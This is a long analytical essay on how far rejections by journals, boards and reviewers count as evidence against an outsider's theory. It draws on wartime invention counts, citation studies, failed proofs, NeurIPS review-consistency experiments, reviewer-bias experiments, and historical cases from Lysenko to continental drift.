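He also reports an analysis of samples from the 110,000. About 75% were amateur attempts to solve a problem by thought alone, with only some of the relevant facts. The other 25% had some merit and seemed to come from people who understood the subject. But 16% of the total were old or no better than existing devices, 7% were impracticable, 1% were Army inventions, and 1% came from inventors who were still working on them. Only about 1% seemed to come from "crazy persons", and most of the writers seemed to want to help their country rather than make money.

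The typical failed proposal came from a sane, well-meaning person who didn't know the field. Some inventors proposed magnets that would have had to act on steel from impossible distances. Others wanted to stop torpedoes before they reached the ship, unaware that many torpedoes explode when something stops them. Whenever newspapers widely reported a sinking, proposals for nets and plates predictably rose within a few days, so many of the 110,000 submissions repeated the same idea.

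At first the board told inventors exactly why it had rejected their work. So many wrote back to argue that the board stopped giving specific reasons. Scott says it seemed almost impossible to convince any inventor by letter, however worthless the invention. Conversation worked better. Many inventors who visited the office and heard the problem explained laughed and left, persuaded that their idea was futile. The researcher's seven form letters may have a similar explanation, since an editor who has spent years arguing with disappointed authors has a reason to send form letters to everyone, including authors who are right.

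The board allowed that an inventor might have found an exception to known physics, but it wanted to see a working model. It once sent a man 90 miles to look at a flywheel that supposedly saved 15% of energy. After a slight push, the wheel stopped about five degrees short of a full turn, and the inventor wanted someone else to get it over the last five. When the board asked him for a working model, he said he did not submit them.

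Other wartime offices kept counts too:

| | Ideas received | Ideas that got further | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 110,000 | 110 sent to committees | 0.1% |
| US Army | 25,000 | 25 judged to be of value | 0.1% |
| France, inventions commission | 44,976 | 1,958 retained | 4.4% |
| France, administration of inventions | 35,313 | 781 passed to technical bureaus | 2.2% |

The two French rows overlap because the commission passed proposals to the administration after November 1915. A British board received about 53,000 proposals up to July 1918, but Scott found no figures for how many the government adopted, so the adoption rate is unknown.

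The French commission kept a share of proposals more than forty times as large as the share the American examiners sent to committees. Scott's explanation is that the French proposals were better because France had long maintained large armies and its own arms factories. He was also impressed by the French facilities for study and experiment. The Naval Consulting Board had no laboratory or experimental staff and had to borrow or pay for whatever it used.

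If the French proposals were better, the American rate reflects the quality of what inventors submitted. If the French were better at developing rough ideas, some of the ideas rejected in America might have succeeded in Paris. The figures can't separate these two explanations, and French officials may also have been more lenient about what they kept.

These figures are acceptance rates, so they don't show how many of the proposals were correct. Nobody went back after the war to build the other 109,890 American ideas, and examiners, like reviewers, make mistakes. The analysis of the samples makes it unlikely that many of these ideas were good, but it came from the same people who had rejected them.

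### Papers that became influential late

Unlike a proposal to a wartime board, which has to decide quickly, a scientific idea can be taken up decades after it is proposed. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which had little initial impact. Researchers can roughly count such cases using citations, which show when other scientists began to use a paper.

*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) examined the citation histories of 450,000 papers indexed in 1980. Sixty of them, or 1.3 in every 10,000, were neglected at first and heavily cited later.

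The number of papers that count as recognised late depends on the definition. The article describes papers that drew few citations for five years and then, over the next 15, received at least 50 citations or ten times their journal's usual number. In the study behind it, *Better late than never?* by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, the 60 papers had at most one citation in their first three years and afterwards had to reach both 50 citations and ten times the journal's level. When the researchers extended the period of neglect to five years and allowed two citations, only 16 papers qualified, about 0.4 in 10,000.

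Neglected papers rarely become highly cited. About 40% of the papers from 1980, or 180,000, received no citations in their first three years. The 60 late successes came from this group and from papers with a single early citation, so fewer than 1 in 3,000 neglected papers later became highly cited. More modest success was also rare. By 2000, a quarter of all the papers had gathered more than 15 citations, compared with only 0.3% of those with none in their first five years.

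None of these figures shows how often *important* papers are neglected. If 4,500 of the 450,000 papers (an invented figure) eventually met the standard for high citation, the 60 late ones would be 1.3% of the important papers, a hundred times the share that Glänzel and Garfield reported. The claim that great work often goes unnoticed at first is about the share of important papers that were neglected. Even if that share were 50%, a neglected paper could still have a very small chance of being great.

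The papers that were recognized late are also poor examples of suppression. One explained why gallium nitride emits yellow light, and other researchers ignored it until the subject became fashionable in the early 1990s. Another, on a spiral tube for keeping the urethra open, was in German. At least one author was not an outsider and had about 100 other publications between 1980 and 1990, about 14% of which received more than 50 citations, with no unusual delay.

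Some papers are largely ignored for years before they are widely cited. Anthony van Raan, who named them "sleeping beauties" in 2004, set thresholds for how long a paper was neglected, how few citations it received in that time, and how many it received in the next four years. About 0.01% of papers qualified, according to Aghayeva's *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. A 2015 study of more than 22 million papers put the share at around 1%, at least a hundred times higher.

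*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, by Qing Ke and colleagues, scores papers without fixed thresholds. The method draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, then measures how far the actual counts fell below the line in the years between. A paper scores high if it had almost no citations for a long time before they rose steeply. The scores formed a continuous range with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any percentage of papers classed as sleeping beauties depends on the chosen cutoff.

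The later study also allowed more time. Herbert Freundlich's 1907 paper on adsorption began to attract regular citations only in the early 2000s, when it became relevant to water purification. A search that stops after 21 years would miss it. So the two results are compatible, and "rare" is a fair description under only one of their definitions. Even the higher figure is a share of published papers, and the researcher's paper has not been published.

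### Failed proofs of famous problems

Mathematics has a much firmer standard of success than citations, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Famous problems also attract many amateurs.

In 1908 the academy in Göttingen announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The academy received 621 attempts in the first year, and none won. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that all 621 would fail is (1 − *p*)⁶²¹, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 1 in 207. The first year's failures alone therefore suggest a success rate below half a per cent. Attempts kept coming for decades, and Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, collected the prize in 1997. His first version, announced in 1993, had a serious gap,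 which he repaired with Richard Taylor the following year.

Another famous problem, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Gerhard Woeginger collected attempts to settle it on *The P-versus-NP page*. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (Lipton, 2020) gives Lipton's co-author Ken Regan's count of the 116 claims listed by September 2016. Of these, 62 concluded that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. Three concluded that the question was unprovable or undecidable, one made no claim, and one concluded both that P equals NP and that it doesn't.

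The two main answers can't both be right, so we can tell without reading the papers that at least 49 of those 111 claims have the wrong conclusion. Regan suspects that "equal" was the more popular answer because finding one fast method seems easier than ruling out infinitely many.

Woeginger's list gives only a rough base rate. Several authors appear more than once, and at least one entry appears to be a joke, arguing that P can't equal NP because somebody would have found the proof by now if it did. The list also includes only claims that Woeginger or his correspondents noticed. Several of these claims had appeared in journals, including one whose stated policy required two positive reviews, so counting published papers as successes would have greatly overstated the success rate.

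Woeginger noted that experts had accepted only one paper on the page, and it did not settle whether P equals NP. In 1986 and 1987, Ted Swart claimed to have proved that they are equal by expressing a hard routing problem as a linear program of manageable size. Mihalis Yannakakis then proved that symmetric programs of Swart's kind would have to be exponentially large. Swart was wrong, but his attempt led to a result about why his approach could not work. A count of successful proposals leaves out such contributions.

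P versus NP was still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026. On that date, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would show that the 49 had the right answer, but not that any of them had a valid argument for it.

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Anyone who had previously claimed to prove the hypothesis can now truthfully say that the hypothesis was right.

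The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't appear to vindicate any earlier rejected attempt. The mathematician Matthew Watkins keeps a list of such attempts, *Proposed (dis)proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which includes an elementary argument from binomial coefficients and several from quantum mechanics. It also includes a 2018 attempt by Michael Atiyah, one of the most eminent mathematicians of his time, who reached it while trying to derive a physical constant. The successful argument extends a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, which was settled long ago. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists its main tools as long chains of theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, all part of established number theory. An old manuscript could still contain a valid proof by some other route. Watkins proposes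 that lecturers have their students take apart the more serious attempts, which might otherwise never get careful attention.

The new proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis also had features that might have counted against it. It came as about 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, without a conventional paper, in a field used to false alarms. Yet two independent checking programs had accepted it by the end of the day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own check finished without errors on 21 November. When a machine can check the answer, the low success rate of unconventional proposals does little to delay a correct one.

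### A programme that tested fringe claims

Checking a physical claim usually costs more than running a program, and scientists seldom check claims that contradict well-tested laws. One exception was NASA's Breakthrough Propulsion Physics project, which ran from 1996 to 2002 and was led by Marc Millis. It looked for ways to travel without propellant, move faster than known limits allow, and power spacecraft by new means.

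Gustave Fralick and Janis Niedra of NASA tested an antenna that, according to its patent, produced far more thrust than ordinary physics predicts. *Experimental Results of Schlicher's Thrusting Antenna* (2001) describes the experiment. They hung the antenna as a three-metre pendulum and fed it bursts of current in time with its swing, so that even small pushes would add up. They used a laser beam to magnify any movement. They saw no motion that matched the pulses and concluded that any thrust was far too small to be useful.

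In *Prospects for Breakthrough Propulsion from Physics* (2004), Millis reviewed 16 research tasks. About a third of the approaches had proved unworkable, about a quarter offered clear opportunities for further research, and the rest remained unresolved. None had produced a new way to propel a spacecraft.

The figure of a quarter is not comparable with the Navy's 1 in 1,000, because being worth another experiment is a much lower standard than being right. Millis's team had also favoured small, affordable tasks that addressed a specific question, so most of the weaker ideas were never tested. Seven years may also be too short a time to judge ideas of this kind. The project does show that an official body sometimes funds claims that most physicists regard as hopeless, and that many of these claims remain undecided rather than clearly failing.

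### Outsiders in problem contests

The best evidence in favour of outsiders comes from contests in which somebody else chose the problem. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and had posted through InnoCentive, a firm that runs prize contests. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged solutions without knowing who had sent them.

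Outside solvers solved about 30% of the problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that people were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field, and that women did significantly better than men. They attribute both results to marginality, arguing that people far from the centre of a field bring different methods and don't share its habits of thought.

The researcher can fairly cite this as evidence that outsiders can contribute, but it supports her less than it seems to. The solvers were outsiders to the field of the problem, but most were trained scientists, and many used a technique routine in their own discipline. The companies had also posted the problems because their specialists were stuck, which favours people who think differently from those specialists. And solvers chose what to attempt, so a chemist who entered a biology contest may have done so only because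 she had an unusually good idea.

The 30% is also a share of problems, not proposals. Each problem attracted around ten submissions on average, so roughly 3% of submissions won. That is still about thirty times the rate at which the Navy's examiners sent ideas to committees. The contestants knew exactly what the company needed and what would count as an answer, whereas most of the Navy's correspondents had only newspapers to go on. When the board issued bulletins explaining its technical problems, it received fewer worthless suggestions, and the average quality of all suggestions rose slightly.

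### Choosing the comparison group

The success rate varies widely depending on which group the researcher is compared with. If she is sending a big idea to people who didn't ask for it, she resembles those who wrote to the Navy, where examiners passed about 1 in 1,000 ideas. If she is an outsider whose answer can be checked, she resembles the contestants, and about 3% of their submissions won. If her theory claims to settle a famous question, she resembles the hundreds of people who tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

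Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every proposal belongs to many groups, and no rule picks out the correct one. A narrower group is usually more informative if its extra features affect success and enough cases remain to count. Only 13.6% of the Navy's sample seemed to come from people who had experimented with their devices. If that share held for all the submissions, and all 110 ideas that reached a committee came from this group, then about 1 in 136 of the group's ideas reached a committee. Experimenting could therefore have improved an inventor's chances by a factor of about seven at most, and they would still have been low.

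People can also cheat by narrowing the comparison group to fit what they have already decided about a theory. An author who compares herself with Galileo and Wegener has chosen a group of rejected people who turned out to be right, so its success rate is 100% by definition. A critic who compares her with inventors of perpetual motion machines has chosen a group whose rate is zero. A fair group is defined only by features that someone could have recorded before knowing the outcome, such as her training, whether her theory gives a definite number, and whether she has tested it.

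She also has to avoid counting her ten rejections twice. She should lower her starting probability for them if it comes from all submitted theories, but not if it comes from theories that ten venues have already rejected. She should likewise count the editor's two sentences about her main equation only once. No published count covers outsiders' theories that an existing measurement seems to contradict, so she will have to start from a broader group and adjust for the measurement herself.

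## How often reviewers reject good work

Besides a starting probability, the researcher needs to know how often a field rejects correct work. Nobody can count these cases directly, because that would require a complete list of correct papers, including unpublished ones. People who study false rejection therefore use indirect measures. Some count the citations that rejected papers later receive. Others give the same paper to two sets of reviewers, or change the author's name to see whether the verdict changes.

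### Papers that three medical journals turned down

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of those, or 80%. Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) describes the results. On average, the rejected papers drew fewer citations than the accepted ones. Papers that editors rejected without consulting reviewers, known as desk rejections, drew fewer citations than papers that reached reviewers. Papers with lower reviewer scores also tended to draw fewer citations.

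However, the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the set, and 12 of those were desk rejections.

But these journals rejected nearly everything. If they had chosen papers at random, each paper that was eventually published somewhere would have had about a 92% chance of rejection, and the chance of all 14 top papers being rejected would have been about one in three. The 12 desk rejections aren't surprising either, since more than three quarters of all the rejected manuscripts had been desk-rejected at least once. The editors showed no sign of recognising the very best papers, which is a failing, but these figures don't show that they were hostile to them.

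Citations are also an awkward measure of a journal's judgement. Traag (2021) points out in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* that leading journals may pick papers that people would have cited anyway, or people may cite papers more because they appeared in a leading journal. If the second effect is large, the average citation gap between accepted and rejected papers overstates how well editors judge papers. The 14 top papers would then be more impressive, because they were highly cited without that advantage.

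Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, replied to the study as executive editor of *The BMJ*. She thinks people who blame peer review for every rejection are confusing it with editorial selection. Reviewers assess whether the authors did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions. Editors choose what will interest their readers, and those at *The BMJ* look for a likely effect on clinical practice, not for future citations. This is a fair defence of the journals, and it also helps researchers interpret a rejection. An editor who refuses a paper as unsuitable for the journal's readers would probably have refused it whether it was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio for that refusal is close to 1.

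A single rejection usually delays a paper's publication rather than preventing it. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 articles that a medical journal had rejected and found that 73% were later published, in 84 journals. They came out an average of 8.8 months later than the articles the journal had accepted.

Editors of ecology journals seem to have judged papers better than editors of the three medical journals did. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* used questionnaires to learn where published papers had previously been rejected. Editors were only 23% as likely to desk-reject a paper that later became highly cited as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review. If "highly cited" stands in for "good", these are likelihood ratios of 0.23 and 0.41. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later gained more citations than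 the median article in the journal that had rejected them. But the questionnaires covered only papers that were eventually published, so good papers whose authors gave up are missing. "Highly cited" also meant the top tenth of the publishing journal, whereas Siler's 14 papers were roughly the top 2% of his set, so editors may recognise good papers and still miss extraordinary ones.

### Two committees for the same paper

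NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted 22 of those.

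The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so their decisions were better than a lottery, but not by much. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. On 24 papers, the reviewers within each committee were unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

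We would see almost exactly these numbers if both committees rejected the same 54% of papers and tossed a coin for each of the other 46%. Each committee would then accept about 23% of all papers, the two would disagree on about 23%, and each would reject about half of the papers the other accepted. Even the best paper could be rejected. Real papers surely vary more smoothly, but this example shows how reviewers can be fairly reliable about weak papers and still treat good ones almost at random.

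Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar conclusion from citations. They looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found no correlation between the reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers had been cited. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They judged that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

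The 2021 figures also give a likelihood ratio for rejection. If "good" means accepted by one committee, the other committee rejected 50.6% of the good papers and 85.1% of the rest. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds that a paper was good by 0.506 ÷ 0.851, or about 0.59, while an acceptance multiplied them by about 3.3. A paper's chance of acceptance by a given committee was 22.7% overall, 14.9% if the other committee had rejected it, and 49.4% if the other committee had accepted it. Beygelzimer and her co-chairs' advice that authors shouldn't be "excessively discouraged" by a rejection seems right, although a rejection was still evidence against a paper.

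"Good" in this calculation means only that another committee liked the paper. Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent committees can still be wrong. If both committees accepted papers based on the number of references, they would agree perfectly and choose badly. A prejudice that all reviewers share would not show up as disagreement.

Most of the disagreements also had little to do with whether a paper was correct. The 2021 chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for that reason, and in two more cases the committees disputed whether the flaw was fatal. The other disagreements were presumably about whether a sound paper was interesting or thorough enough, which is a different problem from an equation that contradicts a measurement.

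The more selective the venues, the more easily bad luck can explain a series of rejections. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at each of ten independent venues would be rejected by all ten once in 1,024 times. If each venue rejected 94% of submissions, as the three medical journals did, an average paper would be rejected by all ten more than half the time. The researcher should therefore look up her venues' acceptance rates before concluding anything from ten rejections. She should also distrust her sense of what she deserved. In a survey at the 2021 conference, the median author predicted about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about a quarter of papers.

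### What has happened since 2021

NeurIPS has not run a third experiment, so the newer figures come from models fitted to public review scores at the ICLR conference. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated how often two committees would have disagreed there between 2017 and 2025, and got 20% to 25% in most versions of the calculation. When tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method somewhat overstated how consistent reviewing was. Huang found no robust trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

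Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that the scores reviewers gave before any discussion became less informative every year from 2023 to 2027. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality faced a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027. The number of reviewed papers more than doubled between 2026 and 2027, to 40,458, but most of that year's decline came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, not from greater disagreement between reviewers.

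These two results are compatible, because Huang used final scores, and reviewers' scores move closer together during discussion. They don't necessarily become more accurate. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the changes in scores without giving the reviewers any new information, agreement rose but the list of accepted papers got worse. Real authors do supply new information when they answer their reviewers, but the public scores can't show how much that helps. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely brought the two committees' average scores closer together.

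The ICLR simulations show how noise affects the likelihood ratio. In them, a paper is good if it belongs in the top 32% by the quality that independent reviewers would agree on, and the conference accepts 32% of papers. In 2023 the simulated conference rejected 32.5% of good papers and 84.7% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.38. By 2027 it rejected 41.5% of good papers and 80.5% of the others, a ratio of 0.52. Rejection was therefore weaker evidence against a paper in 2027 than in 2023, but it was still evidence against it.

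Reviewers' reasons vary as much as their verdicts. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate criticisms. Only 34% of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other's reviews, and a single reviewer raised about 6% of the issues that a very large group would eventually have found. Among criticisms concrete enough to check against the paper, the paper clearly refuted 18%. A language model checked these criticisms against the final versions of the papers, to which authors may have added material in response, so the reviewers' true error rate may have been lower. Even so, the researcher has good reason to check the editor's two sentences about her equation before she accepts them, but no reason to assume they are wrong, since about four in five checkable criticisms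 were not clearly refuted.

### The same paper under another name

Noise affects everyone, but the researcher believes that reviewers are biased against people like her. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published an experiment that seems to support her. They resubmitted 12 articles by authors at prestigious institutions to the psychology journals that had published them, under the names of invented authors at invented, low-status institutions. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review, mostly for "serious methodological flaws", according to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026).

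If each article had faced the same 50.6% risk of rejection as accepted papers at NeurIPS, eight or more of the nine would be rejected only about 2% of the time. But the journals may have been more selective, with a higher risk for every article. Peters and Ceci also didn't resubmit any articles under names like the originals for comparison, so their result cannot separate bias from noise.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects how reviewers judge a paper. They submitted a finance manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher, to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Researchers were also more willing to review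 the paper if it carried Smith's name.

This is strong evidence that an author's name can change a verdict, because the text was identical. But it was one paper in one field, and the gap in status between a Nobel laureate and an unknown is about as wide as possible. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports a much weaker effect from where authors work. The researcher can still reasonably claim that an editor may be harsher on a manuscript with an unfamiliar name and no university attached than on an anonymous one.

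She might also complain that reviewers dislike unconventional ideas, whoever has them. Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow tested this in a study published in 2000. They wrote two versions of a short, methodologically sound report of an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. The versions differed only in the remedy, which was hydroxycitrate, presented as an orthodox drug, in one and homeopathic sulphur in the other. They sent each version to half of a long list of qualified academics, who believed they were reviewing a real submission. The journalist Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for overall importance. The two versions did not differ significantly on eight detailed ratings, including methodology and reliability.

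The experimenters concluded that reviewers were biased against unconventional therapies. The pattern does look like a dislike the reviewers couldn't justify. But the bottom of the importance scale was "trivial even if true", and if homeopathic sulphur suppressed appetite, that would be a far bigger discovery than another working drug. The reviewers probably rated the paper's importance low because they didn't believe it. That may have been a misuse of the scale, but it was not unreasonable, because by Bayes' rule two equally good trials should lead a reader to different conclusions if one remedy was much less plausible beforehand.

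Garrow was surprised that the gap in ratings was so small. He told Watts that a well-conducted trial of an unconventional treatment would still have a good chance of being accepted by an orthodox journal, and he guessed that journals print few such trials because people do few of them.

### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl randomly assigned evaluators to research grant proposals at a leading university, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which doesn't fit the common complaint that experts favour work like theirs.

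Journal reviewers may behave differently. *Is novel research worth doing*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly connected with novelty. In physics, where there was a connection, reviewers preferred papers that combined some unusual sources with a mostly familiar base. More novel papers gathered slightly more citations in their first year.

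The two studies may both be right, because a grant panel has to judge work that nobody has done yet, while a journal reviewer can look at results. Neither study quite measured how reviewers treat the kind of work the researcher has in mind. A paper can have an unusual reference list without claiming that the field's main equation is wrong, and few papers in an ordinary sample make such a claim.

### What noise and bias do to the likelihood ratio

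The researcher is right that reviewers often reject good work, sometimes because of who wrote it. These findings make her rejections weaker evidence against her theory, but she would need something more to count them as evidence for it.

Noise can't do it. Suppose that a field rejects a share *a* of true theories and a larger share *b* of false ones when it judges them on their merits. Now suppose that it decides a share *λ* of cases by lot, and that the lot rejects a share *r* of whatever it is given. The likelihood ratio for a rejection becomes:

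[(1 − λ)a + λr] ÷ [(1 − λ)b + λr]

Noise adds the same amount, λr, to the top and bottom of the ratio. If *a* is smaller than *b*, more noise brings the ratio closer to 1, but the ratio stays below 1 unless the field decides everything by lot.

Bias is more complicated, because its effect depends on whose work it affects. The rates below are invented. In the first field, reviewers judge every theory on its merits, and each of the other fields differs from it in one way.

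| How the field treats outsiders' theories | True ones rejected | False ones rejected | A rejection multiplies the odds by | An acceptance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges all on their merits | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 16 |
| Decides half by a lot that rejects 90% | 55% | 92.5% | 0.59 | 6 |
| Refuses half unread, judges the rest | 60% | 97.5% | 0.62 | 16 |
| Refuses all unread | 100% | 100% | 1 | (none accepted) |
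| Blocks half of the true ones it would have accepted | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 8 |
| Blocks every true one | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 0 |

A field that refuses half of outsiders' work unread treats them very unfairly, rejecting three times as many of their true theories as the fair field does. Yet a rejection from it still counts against a theory, because the field also refuses false theories unread and then rejects nearly all of the false ones it reads. An acceptance counts for as much as one from the fair field, since every accepted theory has passed the same test. Noise is worse in this respect because it also makes acceptances weaker evidence.

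In the fifth row, the bias affects only true theories, but a rejection still lowers the odds that a theory is true, because the field rejects a larger share of the false ones. The bias would have to block about 94% of the true theories the field would otherwise have accepted, and none of the false ones, to raise the ratio to 1. Even if it blocked every true theory, the ratio would rise only to its upper bound of 1.05.

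None of the experiments on bias can show that a field behaves like the last row. Huber and colleagues varied the name on one manuscript, and Resch, Ernst and Garrow varied the remedy in one invented trial. To find out whether reviewers are harder on outsiders who are right than on outsiders who are wrong, someone would have to send out correct and incorrect papers under both insiders' and outsiders' names and compare the four rejection rates.

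Reviewers who marked down unfamiliar work would probably reject outsiders' false theories at least as often as their true ones, so this bias is unlikely to make rejection evidence for the researcher's theory. False theories are probably at least as novel as true ones, because only a true theory has to agree with every sound measurement already made, which rules out most ways of being original.

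## How to tell suppression from ordinary error

Even if the researcher could prove that an editor refuses all outsiders, she still wouldn't know whether her equation is right. People have blocked both true and false theories for bad reasons, and have rejected both for respectable ones. History has a well-documented case of each combination:

| | Right, or largely right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked for reasons other than its merits | Genetics in the Soviet Union | Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* |
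| Rejected for stated scientific reasons | Wegener's continental drift | N-rays |

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes exist and claimed that plants pass on changes caused by their surroundings. Stalin backed him. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and several geneticists recanted before the meeting ended. Officials then dismissed geneticists, shut laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Lysenko kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964. The geneticists were right, but the evidence for that came from breeding experiments that laboratories outside Stalin's control could repeat, not from the arrests.

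In 1950 the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky published *Worlds in Collision*, which argued that Venus had shot out of Jupiter as a comet and passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC, causing the plagues of Egypt. Before the book appeared, the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley wrote to its publisher, Macmillan, threatening to cut his ties with the firm. Other scientists threatened to boycott its textbooks. Within a few months of publication, Macmillan had handed the book, by then a bestseller, to Doubleday and dismissed the editor responsible. Shapley objected because he thought the book was nonsense, but Macmillan gave it up to protect its textbook sales, which had no bearing on whether Velikovsky was right.

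Scientists tried to suppress Velikovsky's book with a boycott, but his theory was still wrong. No known process could have turned a comet's stretched orbit into Venus's nearly circular one in so short a time, and ice cores from Greenland show no trace of the worldwide catastrophes he described. His defenders point out that he correctly predicted that Venus would be hot, but he thought the heat was left over from the planet's recent birth. Venus is hot because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat from the sun. Carl Sagan, who wrote a long critique of the book, thought the attempt to suppress it was worse than its errors. The boycott also gave Velikovsky's admirers a real grievance, which they could raise instead of answering questions about the orbit.

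In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation that made a faint spark look slightly brighter. He called it N-rays, after his city. Dozens of French scientists reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists in Germany and Britain could not. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in September 1904. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenters kept reporting the rays at the same positions. Wood published his account in *Nature* that month, and interest in N-rays soon collapsed outside Nancy. Nobody had blocked Blondlot's work; the French Academy of Sciences had printed his papers, and it gave him a prize the same year.

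### How geologists and doctors changed their minds

Wegener, a meteorologist, argued that Africa and South America were once joined, because their coasts fit together and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists considered his argument. Publishers translated his book into several languages, and American petroleum geologists held a symposium on continental drift in 1926.

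Wegener's critics gave reasons that others could check. He had suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener had also inferred from old longitude measurements that Greenland was moving west by many metres a year, but continents move only a few centimetres a year. The critics were right on both points, although Wegener was right that continents move.

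The evidence that changed geologists' minds came from measurements nobody could have made in 1912. In the 1950s physicists studied the magnetism that rocks preserve from the time they formed. Rocks in Europe and North America recorded different positions for the magnetic pole, and the records could be reconciled only if the two continents had moved apart. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, which would leave matching stripes on both sides of a ridge. A survey published in 1966 found an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern across a ridge in the Pacific. Most geologists accepted continental drift within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it. The stripes would have been equally good evidence if geologists had accepted the theory in 1912.

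Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, waited about a decade for acceptance of their theory that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. Doctors at the time usually blamed ulcers on acid and stress. Marshall grew the bacterium in 1982. The next year, the Australian society of gastroenterologists rejected his conference abstract, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. But *The Lancet* published Marshall and Warren's letters in 1983 and their paper in 1984, and other laboratories soon found the bacterium too.

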